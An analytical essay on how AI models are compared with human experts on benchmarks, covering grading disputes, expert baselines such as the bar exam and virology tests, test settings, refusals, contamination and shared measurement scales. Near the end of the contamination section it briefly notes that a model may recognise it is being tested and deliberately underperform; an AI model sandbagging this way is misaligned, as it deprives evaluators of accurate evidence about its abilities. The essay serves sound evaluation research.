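All five models also gave zero to some answers that the human markers had given full marks, 9 times without the official solution and 12 times with it. In one case the key gave 9.4 yards and the answer was 9.361. Such marking could lower experts' scores in a comparison with a model if the experts round or phrase things as people do in their laboratory, while the model writes more like the textbook the key is based on. The Durham study can't show whether this happens, because GPT-3.5 wrote all 1,151 answers.

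### Grading long answers

Long answers are closest to what specialists produce and leave the least room for guessing, but graders often disagree about their quality. Yeadon and colleagues had five people mark 55 sets of short physics essays. The average correlation between two people's rankings was 0.05, which is almost no agreement, and the models' rankings correlated no better with the average human mark. Agreement was much better on scientific plots, where the three models that could read images had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with the human marks. The disagreement therefore seems to come more from judging prose as a whole than from the lack of a single right answer.

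When the researchers showed the models example essays with their marks, the models' average error fell from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, which is less than the average difference of 6.8 between two people's marks. The models still couldn't rank the essays, although their low error could easily be mistaken for superhuman grading. The error fell because their marks had moved towards the middle of the human range, where most of the human marks were.

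The models also gave AI-written essays lower marks than human-written ones in nearly all conditions, whereas the human markers gave the two groups almost identical averages (66.4 and 66.2). In a comparison between experts and a model, a grader that marked this way would put the model at a disadvantage even if the answers were anonymous.

*CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), a climate science benchmark from a team led by Google DeepMind, shows how much the choice of grader can change the result. It uses real questions from users of a climate chatbot and asks for answers of about 500 words with references. For the human entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted each answer and a person, usually a PhD student or postdoc in the field, revised it. The researchers entered the best-ranked of these "hybrid" answers for each question, so the benchmark compares newer models with people who had help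 from a weaker one.

Human and model graders disagreed about whether GPT-5 gave better answers than experts working with AI. Graders compared two answers at a time, and the researchers turned the verdicts into chess-style ratings, in which a 200-point lead means winning about three times in four. The model grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a marking guide for each question. It ranked GPT-5 first of seven with 1150 and the AI-assisted experts fifth with 945. Climate experts judged five of the seven and ranked GPT-5 last with 906. They ranked the AI-assisted experts second with 1015, behind Claude Opus 4.1.

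Huebscher and colleagues agree with the model grader. They suggest that the experts had grown used to Gemini's style while preparing the benchmark, and marked GPT-5 down for its terse, mathematical writing and lack of images. Six senior scientists then judged 72 of the disputed pairs and, like the model grader, rated GPT-5 above the hybrid answers. The explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The margins of error on the scientists' ratings exceed 100 points, and the same scientists had edited the marking guides that the model grader used, so their agreement with it isn't independent.

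The graders disagreed less about knowledge alone. The experts ranked the hybrid answers last of five for knowledge, and the model grader ranked them sixth of seven. Both gave the hybrid answers by far the highest ratings for images, which probably explains much of their good overall standing with the experts. The claim that the models knew more than the AI-assisted experts is therefore better supported than the claim that the models wrote better answers.

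The long format also revealed that the models hallucinated between 10% and 25% of their references. A multiple-choice test would have missed this fault because models only have to pick an option, not give references.

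## Were the experts tested fairly?

Experts who are rushed, tired or poorly paid score below their real ability, which makes the model they are compared with look better than it should. Zhang and colleagues describe the conditions behind the experts' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and its sister tests. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, had never seen it before, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

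### Who counts as an expert

"Expert virologist" could mean a professor who has run a laboratory for twenty years or a doctoral student in her second year. A looser definition usually lowers the expert baseline. The effect of recruitment is harder to predict, because testers who recruit through their own professional networks might get unusually able people or just people with time to spare.

The clearest example of how much the comparison group matters comes from law. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. A separate paper put its Uniform Bar Exam score at 297, enough to pass in every jurisdiction, according to Tech Brew (2024). The exam's results don't include percentiles, as Fast Company Middle East points out, so somebody had to choose a group of people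 to compare the 297 with.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) traced GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile result to approximate score-to-percentile conversions for the February exam in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and as a group they score well below the usual level. Martínez then compared GPT-4 with other groups of test-takers.

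| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile |
|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th |
| July test-takers | about 69th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd |

GPT-4's answers and score are the same in every row. On the essays alone, Martínez put it at the 42nd percentile of first-time test-takers. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected an earlier version of his estimate. His figure for first-time test-takers also rests on statistical assumptions. But the point about February is hard to dispute, because a group with many people who have already failed the exam is easy to beat.

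The right comparison group depends on the claim. Martínez suggested first-time test-takers as the most accurate general comparison, and people who passed if the claim is about "an actual lawyer" (Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*). Since GPT-4 passed, excluding people who failed can only lower its percentile. For example, if a quarter of first-time test-takers fail, the 62nd percentile becomes (62 − 25)/(100 − 25), or about the 49th. GPT-4's score would then be about average for a new lawyer, whereas the headline claim was that it beat nine out of ten people.

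The claim that o3 outscored 94% of virologists depends on which virologists took the test. If the testers had added first-year students to the sample, the percentage would probably have gone up with no change in o3's answers.

Matching the questions to each expert's specialty raises the expert baseline. The virologists answered questions in their own sub-areas, so o3 wasn't beating influenza specialists on questions about plant viruses. This is the best argument that the test was fair to the experts. The matching even gave them an advantage, since each expert needed to know only their own sub-areas while o3 was tested on all of them. However, a sub-area can still be broad, and a specialist may know one part of it well and another poorly. Specialists can also run out of time, even on questions that match their knowledge exactly.

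### Time, resources and colleagues

At 15 to 30 minutes per question, one person would need 80 to 161 hours, or two to four working weeks, to answer all 322 questions, so a time limit is understandable. But a short limit lowers the baseline if a question takes longer to work through. The outsiders who attempted GPQA spent over 35 minutes per question on average, more than the virologists' maximum.

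Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI outscored experts on three of four tests, but the novices had more time. On the virology test and related tests, they could spend up to an hour and a half on each question, three to six times the experts' limit. The novices had to record their best guess every 30 minutes, so it would be fairer to compare their scores at the first checkpoint with the experts' scores.

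Longer time limits would probably have raised the virologists' scores, but it is hard to guess by how much. The scores of novices without AI barely changed from one checkpoint to the next, which is indirect evidence that the gain might have been small. But specialists should be able to do more than novices with an extra hour of searching, because they know which papers to look for and are more likely to recognise the answer when they find it. A small trial could test this by giving a few virologists 90 minutes per question and comparing their scores with those of colleagues who get 30.

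Internet access raises the baseline, but when a benchmark's questions are public, experts may score higher because they found the answers online. A few of the novices found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and the biology benchmark LAB-Bench posted in full online. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers and stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early.

ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark from 2025, compared chemists who had tools with chemists who didn't. The difference between the two groups' scores shows how much of the expert score comes from looking things up or calculating. The design also allows matched comparisons between chemists and models, either without tools to test what each knows or with tools to test what each can do. Comparing a chemist who has no tools with a model that can search the web would test neither.

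Banning experts from consulting colleagues lowers the human baseline because it removes one of the main ways specialists solve problems. A virologist whose experiment has failed would normally ask a colleague who has had the same trouble. She might also repeat one step with a control, or leave the problem overnight. She knows the history of her own experiment too, whereas a test question gives her a paragraph of text and perhaps an image.

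The same restrictions applied to o3, which couldn't telephone a colleague or repeat an experiment either, but they limit what the result means. The test compares o3 with a virologist who works alone at a desk for half an hour on somebody else's problem. That is reasonably close to emailing an expert for quick written advice, which is also what a chatbot offers, so the comparison has some bearing on risk. However, it doesn't closely reflect how a laboratory gets a difficult procedure to work.

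### Effort, practice and hidden help

How experts are paid affects how hard they try. An expert who earns a flat fee per question earns the most per hour by answering quickly. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but gives her little reason to struggle with a question she finds tedious. A bonus for correct answers is the most obvious way to raise the human baseline towards what experts can do.

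Unfortunately, a bonus also makes it more tempting to ask a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of their novices had secretly used AI, but argued that most of those doing the written tasks had little reason to, since they were in-person staff on hourly pay with no bonus. This argument is sensible, but it also implies that those novices had little financial reason to persist. Participants can also use AI by accident. Novices in the group without AI had to use Google's "Web" tab because an ordinary search would have shown them an AI-written summary.

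Secret AI use usually raises the expert baseline, so it works against the model. Suppose experts would score *E* by themselves, the model scores *M*, and the experts copy a share *s* of their answers from the model. Then the measured baseline is

(1 − s)E + sM,

and the model's measured lead is (1 − s)(M − E). With a true expert score of 20%, a model score of 45% and one answer in ten copied, the baseline rises to 22.5% and the lead falls from 25 points to 22.5. Copying from the model can hide part of its lead but can't create one. Critics who think the virologists' baseline is too low therefore can't blame cheating. The problem matters more for future baselines, because specialists increasingly use AI at work and may find it hard to do without.

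Fatigue lowers the human baseline, since twenty questions at half an hour each make a ten-hour day, and under all-or-nothing scoring a tired expert can lose a whole question through one slip. Unfamiliarity with the format also lowers the baseline, but that effect should fade with practice. Because fatigue lowers scores over a session while practice raises them, the two can cancel out, so steady scores don't rule out either. Testers can avoid much of the problem by giving experts practice questions first and spreading the real ones over several days.

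Practice effects can be large. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models design machine-learning experiments. On each of eight tasks, the person or model described experiments in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported back. An automated monitor rejected descriptions that broke the rules. It rejected the human experts' descriptions at a 69% lower rate in the last 10 hours of computing time than in the first 10. Three quarters of the rejections were for leaving out necessary details, so the experts were apparently learning how much detail to include.

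The runs behind the expert baseline averaged 5.6 rejections out of about 49 proposals, while the best models had fewer than one out of about 24. Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard this as clear evidence that they underestimated the experts, because a rejected proposal used no computing time and none of the human runs reached the overall limit of 120 hours. That seems fair, but a virologist with half an hour per question doesn't have the time their experts had to make mistakes while learning the format.

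The experts in TasteVal had much better conditions than the virologists in other respects too. The 24 participants had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short literature review, knowing only in outline what the problem would be. They then worked under the same limits on time and computing as the models, with the same coding agent, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The median expert worked for 67 hours.

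Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still did better. The experts needed about 2.3 times as much computing time as the model to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). They were well prepared and had plenty of time, so their loss is harder to explain by the way they were tested. The result concerns AI research and has no direct bearing on virology, but the method could be copied.

Preparing experts this thoroughly is expensive. Each expert's run cost an average of $9,123, presumably mostly for salary at $119 an hour, so the 24 runs came to about $219,000. Doing the same for every question in a benchmark with hundreds of short questions would cost too much, but researchers could do it for a small random sample and check whether the experts scored much higher on those questions than under the usual conditions.

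### An average expert, the best expert or a team

The virologists' 22.1% is an average, whereas the baseline in TasteVal is the best human attempt at each task, which is a more demanding standard. Comparing a model with the average shows whether it does better than a typical specialist, while comparing it with the best attempt shows whether anyone in the sample can still beat it. Both comparisons are reasonable, but "outperforms human experts" could describe either.

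A best score also depends on how many people took part. If experts' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of two experts will score about 46 on average, the best of three about 48, and the best of ten about 55. Part of this increase is luck, because the top scorer tends to have had a good day as well as having ability. So a report that a model "beat the best expert" means little unless it gives the number of experts.

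In TasteVal, about three people attempted each task. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best of them with the model's average over six runs, which favours the humans. A clear win for the model is therefore more convincing than usual, while a narrow loss is weaker evidence that the model is worse. Among the models tested in the standard setup, only Opus 5.5 won clearly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed less computing time than the experts on the central estimate (a ratio of 1.6), but the confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 3.02, so it may have been no better than they were.

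Taking the best attempt at each task also combines the strengths of several people. If one potter scores 80 on glazes and 40 on kilns, and another scores 40 and 80, each averages 60, but the best-per-task baseline is 80. That baseline represents a workshop that always gives each job to the person best at it, which real workshops do only sometimes.

A team baseline comes closer to how laboratories work, and it could be much higher than an individual one. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and three such people vote on it independently, the majority is right with probability

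p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three virologists each judge 74% of statements correctly, each will get about 22% of five-statement questions entirely right. Taking their majority vote on each statement raises accuracy to 83% of statements and 40% of questions, nearly doubling the question score without any change in what the virologists know.

Virologists have read many of the same textbooks and would share some mistakes, so voting would help less than if their mistakes were independent. Discussion might help more, if one member knows the answer and can convince the others. The testers could roughly estimate a group's score without running a new test, by taking each question that three or more virologists answered and scoring the majority vote of their existing answers. If o3 also beat those combined answers, the claim that it outperforms experts would be much stronger.

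### Reporting the baseline

Readers can make these judgements only if the developer reports how the experts were tested. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for the reports AI companies publish about chemical and biological tests of their models, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 specialists from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Each requirement in the standard has a minimum version, which earns partial credit, and a fuller version.

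For a human baseline, the minimum is to state how many people took part, what qualifications and field of expertise they had, how they scored, how long they were given and what resources they could use. Full credit also requires the report to

- explain how the testers recruited the participants, and disclose anything likely to bias the sample;
- give the uncertainty in the human score, and any important differences between the experts' test and the model's;
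- describe how the testers motivated people, and how long a typical question actually took.

The company's own report has to include all of this, even if somebody else collected the baseline. A company that quotes the virologists' 22.1% would have to state the time limit and the ban on consulting colleagues alongside it. For full credit, it would also have to describe what the virologists were offered for doing well. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good practice, in which fifteen experts receive $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores, and afterwards rate how hard they tried. The rating would be easy to add and would help readers of almost any baseline.

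The standard covers only reporting, so a company could rush its experts, say so, and still receive full credit. A company may also leave out a human baseline if it explains why. One acceptable reason is that weaker models have already scored far above experts on the test. This saves money when the outcome seems obvious, but if the original experts were badly tested, they may never be tested properly, and every later model's lead over them will be misleading too.

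McCaslin and colleagues warn that failing to get the best performance from human participants can make the baseline artificially low and lead people to overstate a model's risk. Companies and governments often treat expert-level performance as a sign of danger. Suppose a company's policy is to add safeguards when a model scores above the expert average. Rushed experts average 22%, so a model that scores 30% triggers the policy. If the same experts would have averaged 35% with more time and a colleague to talk to, the model should not have triggered it, and the added safeguards may block legitimate questions from biologists.

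Testers can also set the human baseline too high. If experts secretly use AI, or the baseline is the best score among fifty people, a capable model could look less worrying than it is. So testers shouldn't just aim for the highest human score. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that, where possible, the time allowed should resemble the conditions potential attackers would face, and an attacker may have months. When the right conditions are unclear, a developer can test one group of experts under tight limits and another under generous ones, and see whether the model beats both.

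## Was the model tested fairly, and had it seen the questions?

How testers run a model also affects its score. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. It attributed the gap to different settings, but couldn't tell which ones because testers often don't publish their prompts.

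### Prompts, tools and software

The wording of the prompt seems to matter less for recent models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are), and the scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, a single score has a standard error of about three points, so the whole spread could be chance. Asking a model to act as a specialist doesn't help much. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), instructions describing a scientific profession changed scores on 280 questions by 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 points in three runs.

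Prompts made more difference in *From Canonical to Complex* (2025), which compared 17 of them on thermodynamics questions. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%. Each average came from three runs and had a random error of about three points, so the best and worst of 17 equally good prompts would differ by roughly 11 points by chance. The real gap between the best and worst prompts is therefore probably smaller than 18 points. A tester who tries 17 prompts and reports the best result is also partly reporting luck. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on practice questions.

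Worked examples can have a large effect, as they did when models marked essays in the Durham study. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can also raise scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that techniques such as training a model to use tools can make it perform as well as a significantly larger model.

Tools raise scores moderately on difficult knowledge questions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on Phan and colleagues' exam without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution, according to published notes on the company's own report. Tools matter more when the task has many steps. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold, the software that runs a model and gives it tools, changed GPT-5's score on a programming benchmark by up to 11%.

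Technical faults cause some low scores. Epoch AI bought access to the same open models from different companies and found that some companies returned empty or cut-off answers. One company never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so its results were the same at all three reasoning levels. A tester who used only that company might conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help.

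### How many attempts?

The best recent measurements of reasoning budgets and repeated attempts come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. They let the models use far more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than testers usually allow. The models could reconsider an answer and submit another, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

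The table gives average gains in percentage points on the non-multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam and on HealthBench, a test of medical advice.

| Change | Humanity's Last Exam | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Larger token budget | +11.9 | +0.3 |
| Repeated submissions, counting the best | +17.3 | +14.2 |
| Ten separate attempts instead of one, with the same total budget | +18.9 | +28.3 |

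The rows overlap, so their gains can't be added together. On Humanity's Last Exam, models used much of the extra budget in the first row for many short attempts, so that row isn't clear evidence that they answer hard questions better if they think for longer. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model couldn't identify which one, so extra submissions could never lower a score. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks.

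Repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the models were told whether they were right, and 9.3 points when they weren't. No specialist in the comparisons so far was told that an answer was wrong and allowed to try again.

On tests with answer options, repeated attempts can produce high scores without any knowledge. Ten independent blind guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time. A multiple-response question with five statements has 32 possible answers, so ten different guesses include the right one 31% of the time, which is higher than the virologists' average of 22.1%.

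Testers can also use repeated runs to set a stricter standard. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, gave GPT-4o each question in GPQA Diamond 100 times. The model scored 22 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing when most of the answers to a question had to be right for it to count as passed. The margin fell to 11 points when at least 90 answers had to be right, and to 5 when all 100 did. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones are probably more consistent. The 25% baseline is also too high for the strictest rule, since somebody who guessed afresh each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row.

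Nobody asked the specialists the same question 100 times, so we don't know how consistent they are. The fairest equivalent of an expert's single answer is the model's average over many runs. But an overall average can hide large changes on individual questions. Opening the prompt with "Please" or "I order you" barely changed GPT-4o's overall score, but it changed accuracy on some questions by more than 60 percentage points, in both directions.

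### Refusals counted as wrong answers

Models often refuse questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal normally scores zero. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and answers a share *a* of the others correctly, then

score = (1 − r)a.

A model that refuses 30% of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right scores 42% if refusals count as errors and 60% if they are excluded. Which score is better depends on the claim. For a virologist who wants help from the public version, a refusal is as useless as a wrong answer. But if the claim is about what the model is able to answer, counting refusals as errors leaves out correct answers that somebody might get by bypassing the safeguards.

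Leaving out the refused questions doesn't fully solve the problem, because they are unlikely to be a random sample. If the model refuses the most specialised questions, the remaining ones may be easier. The testers would at least have to recalculate the experts' score on the same questions.

A better solution is to test the model without safeguards. Anthropic did this for cybersecurity and found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most tests. With safeguards on, the two performed about equally, so testing only with safeguards would have hidden the improvement. But removing safeguards can occasionally lower scores. McCaslin and colleagues mention two chemical and biological tests on which an OpenAI model scored higher with safeguards than without, perhaps because the training that stopped it refusing also damaged its abilities. They recommend testing both versions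 and reporting how many questions the model refused.

### What would equal conditions be?

The simplest way to make the comparison fair is to give both sides the same resources. Ho and Berg report that the virologists had internet access, so by this standard the model should have it too. But unequal resources don't always invalidate a comparison. If a model answers from memory and still beats experts who could search the web, its lead is more impressive, because web access would probably have raised its score. If it loses, we can't tell whether it lacked the ability or only needed web access.

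Giving both sides the same amount of time makes less sense. A model may answer in seconds, so it could make hundreds of attempts in the half hour that a virologist gets for one question. Giving both sides the same budget is more reasonable but allows a similar number of attempts. TasteVal's experts earned $119 an hour, so half an hour of their time costs about $60. If one answer from a model costs 50 cents, that would buy 120 answers.

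Those 120 answers are only more useful than a single answer if somebody can pick out the right one. A programmer can run each piece of code to see whether it works, but somebody with a failed experiment may have to repeat the experiment to test each suggestion, which could take days. McFadyen and colleagues therefore consider feedback on correctness realistic where an independent check already exists, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

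Without such a check, the tester can ask the model the same question many times and take its most common answer. This is a fair use of the model's speed, but it is equivalent to a majority vote among experts, which can score much higher than one expert. Testers should therefore compare the model's pooled answer with a pooled answer from several virologists.

Completely equal conditions are probably impossible and aren't always desirable. If the claim is that a model gives better quick advice than a specialist, each should have whatever it would normally have when giving such advice. For people and most current chatbots, that includes a search engine. If the claim is about knowledge alone, neither should have one.

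### Typical performance or best performance?

Many disagreements about fairness come from mixing two kinds of comparison. One compares typical performance, which is the average score under ordinary conditions, such as one answer from a standard chatbot against one answer from a working virologist. The other compares best achievable performance, which is the score after the testers have done everything they reasonably can to help both sides. The model gets the best prompt, tools and number of attempts, and the experts get preparation, plenty of time and help from colleagues.

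In an invented report that McCaslin and colleagues offer as an example of good practice, the experts average 62%. The model averages 47% over ten runs but scores 69% on its best run. The model clearly loses on average, yet a company that reported only the best run could claim a win. Part of that best score is luck, because given the variation between runs, we would expect the best of ten to reach about 60% even if all ten were equally good attempts.

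It makes sense to measure a model's best performance, since a determined user will try more than once. But it is a mistake to say that the model "outperforms experts" after comparing its best performance with their typical performance. Giving the model one attempt with a plain prompt and comparing it with experts who had days to prepare is also unfair, because it makes the model look worse than it is.

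### Contamination

A model may also score well because its training data contained the questions. Developers train models on text from the web, where most benchmarks are freely available. Even if a developer removes the original files, blog posts or lecture notes may discuss the same questions in different words. Companies also fine-tune models on collections of exam questions that may overlap with a benchmark, and someone could include the benchmark on purpose.

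The possible effect on a score is easy to work out. If a model would get a share *a* of the questions right by itself and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of them, chosen at random, its score rises by

c(1 − a),

because memorising helps only on questions that it would otherwise get wrong. Take a model that knows as much as the specialists who score 70% on GPQA Diamond. To reach Gemini's 95%, it would need to have memorised 83% of the questions. That is implausible if questions leak one at a time through blog posts. It is much less so if the whole file ended up in the training data.

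Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so they look for indirect signs that a model has seen the questions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

First they took 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and searched the web for each one. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five search results and the correct answer appeared there word for word. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. The figure measures how many questions are easy to find online, which is only a rough guide to what the models saw in training. Results for single subjects are very uncertain because each subject had only nine questions. The 66.7% for philosophy, for example, is six questions out of nine.

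Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that contamination adds 5.4 points to accuracy in science and engineering subjects. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, multiplying the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by a fixed factor of 0.4, so the estimate is only as reliable as that factor.

Their third method was to hide a word in the question, or one entire wrong answer option, and see whether six models could fill it in. It flagged 72.5% of the questions, which is probably far too many. Someone who knows the subject can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and wrong options tend to resemble the options still visible.

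### Does rewording reveal memorisation?

The second method is the most relevant to comparisons with experts, because it tests whether the models' scores depend on familiar wording. Reddy M and Karmakar took 100 different MMLU questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write a plain paraphrase of each, as well as a version that replaced names with indirect descriptions. In the indirect version, a question about Paris might refer to "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands". Average accuracy across the six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the paraphrases and to 54.5% on the indirect versions.

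The researchers conclude that much of the models' performance reflects familiarity with the questions. But an indirect description also adds a step, because the solver has to work out what it refers to. Suppose a solver fails at this step on about 19% of the questions and guesses among the four options on those. Accuracy would fall from 61.5% to 54.5% even if the solver had memorised none of the questions.

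Paraphrasing a question shouldn't add a step, so the 5.1-point drop on the paraphrased questions is better evidence that the models had seen the originals. But GPT-4o may have changed the meaning of some questions, and Reddy M and Karmakar don't describe any human check of the paraphrases. If GPT-4o had spoiled 14% of the questions so badly that the models could only guess, that would account for the whole drop.

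The pattern across subjects doesn't clearly support memorisation either. Accuracy on the indirect versions fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points in each. Reddy M and Karmakar say this matches the high contamination in those subjects, but the broader categories containing them had flag rates of 12.7% and 10.3%, below the overall 13.8%. Accuracy in mathematics fell by only 5.1 points, although science and engineering had the highest flag rate. A simpler explanation is that law and ethics questions often depend on exact wording, so rewriting distorts them more.

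The results also vary a lot between models. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o gained 0.6, perhaps because it had written them. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions, barely above guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual kind of memorisation, but faulty testing, such as a limit that cut off its answers, seems more likely. The average drop is also uncertain, because the paper's results by subject give 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

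Giving both versions to specialists would settle much of this. If lawyers also lost 20 points on the rewritten law questions, the rewriting made the questions harder. If the lawyers lost 5 points and the models lost 20, memorisation would be the obvious explanation for the other 15 or so. Rewriting the questions that the web search had flagged, and a similar number that it hadn't, would also help to show whether scores fell more on the flagged ones.

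### Keeping the questions secret

Benchmark makers can try to keep their questions out of training data with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that they put in every file of the benchmark. Developers can search their data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the benchmark's files or a page that quoted the string. But the method depends on developers cooperating, and it fails when somebody copies a question without the string.

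Not publishing the questions protects them better, though not completely, because testers usually have to send each question to a company's computers to get an answer. According to Epoch AI, a developer's own service often has weaker data security guarantees than services run by other companies, but Epoch AI found many of the technical faults in those other services. So testers may have to choose between keeping the questions safe and getting the model's best performance.

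A model with web search may also find the benchmark's answers online during the test. For the Mythos Preview result with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam. Another model then read the transcripts, and answers confirmed to have been looked up were counted as wrong. Experts with internet access need the same rule, or the comparison will favour them.

Secrecy makes a benchmark much harder to check. FutureHouse could find wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public. In a private test, the same errors might have gone unnoticed for years. Another reason to keep biology questions private is that the most realistic ones could help someone do harm. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* suggests sharing private tests with outside auditors and describing the methods in detail, but says this only partly replaces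 open scrutiny. McCaslin and colleagues likewise let companies withhold sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and the company publishes that body's statement.

A useful compromise is to split the questions at random, publish half and keep the rest private. Outsiders can then examine the public half, and a model that does much better on it than on the private half has probably seen the public questions. This check needs a lot of questions, though. With 100 in each half and a model that scores around 80%, a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be chance.

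Contamination makes scores too high, but a model may also recognise that it is being tested and underperform on purpose. SecureBio says nobody has conclusively solved this problem. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model lacks an ability.

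## Can people and models be placed on one scale?

Even if the answer key is right, the format is fair and the testers got the best performance from both, a virologist and a model that each score 60% may still differ in everything the test leaves out. When a virologist answers hard questions about failed experiments, an employer can reasonably infer that she also handles samples carefully and notices odd results. The questions don't test those skills, but people usually learn them during the same years in a laboratory in which they learn the answers.

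A bicycle shop could use a written quiz to hire mechanics because almost everyone who knows how to fix a slipping chain has fixed one. The quiz wouldn't work for an applicant who had read every repair manual but never held a spanner, though few such people apply. A model that learned about bicycles from text is in the same position as that applicant, so evidence that the quiz works for people doesn't show that it works for the model.

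### What a common scale requires

Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the ability behind them, y is a particular level of that ability, and g is a group. F is the distribution of answers, meaning how likely each possible set of answers is. Among test-takers with the same ability, group membership should not affect this distribution. If it does, the same score can reflect different abilities in the two groups.

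Differential item functioning is a failure of this property on a single question. It occurs when test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering the question correctly. A lower score for one group isn't enough to show it, because that group may know less.

To compare test-takers "with the same ability", researchers need an estimate of ability. Many use item response theory, which relates each answer to the test-taker and the question:

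P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

P(correct) is the chance of a right answer, and exp is the exponential function. θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and *b* is the question's difficulty, in the same units. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The number *a*, called discrimination, sets how quickly the chance rises with ability. A test-taker whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance if *a* is 1 and an 88% chance if *a* is 2. For multiple-choice tests, researchers often add a minimum chance to account for guessing.

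People and models share a scale only if each question has the same discrimination (*a*) and difficulty (*b*) for both. Suppose two questions have *a* = 1. For people, the first has a difficulty of −1 and the second a difficulty of 1, while for models the difficulties are reversed. At an ability of 0, a person has a 73% chance of answering the first question correctly and a 27% chance on the second, while a model has chances of 27% and 73%. Both average 50%, but their shared ability of 0 does not show which question either is more likely to get right.

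The formula also can't distinguish a group that is one unit more able from a group for which every question is one unit easier, because only the difference θ − b affects the answers. If some irrelevant advantage, such as never getting tired, helped models equally on all questions, it would raise their estimated ability. An analysis of differential item functioning wouldn't detect this bias, because it only finds questions that favour one group more than the rest of the test does.

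The software will produce an ability estimate whether or not the scale fits. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) placed models' responses on a scale of computer skills that researchers had calibrated on people. The models averaged 2.72 and the people 0.31. The test's developers would have added only harder questions if they had relied on the models' responses, but the people's responses showed a need for easier ones too.

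### Same total, different questions

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared six chatbots with 931 students on a 22-question chemistry test. They also compared the chatbots with over 4,800 people on the 40 quantitative questions of a university entrance exam. They ran each chatbot 20 times. The chatbots did slightly better than the students in chemistry overall, but the two groups' results were far apart on some questions.

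| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | 37% | 80% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |
| Average of all 22 | 71% | 76% |

For each question, the researchers compared students with chatbots that had done equally well on the rest of the test. One of their two methods found sizeable differences on ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 entrance exam questions. The other method flagged more questions.

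The score on the rest of the test is a doubtful measure of equal ability when nearly half of the questions work differently for the two groups. Also, 20 runs of one chatbot are not equivalent to 20 independent students, so the 24% on question 22 could mean that one or two of the six chatbots nearly always got it right and the others nearly always got it wrong. The results therefore describe six particular systems, three of them already outdated when the experiment took place.

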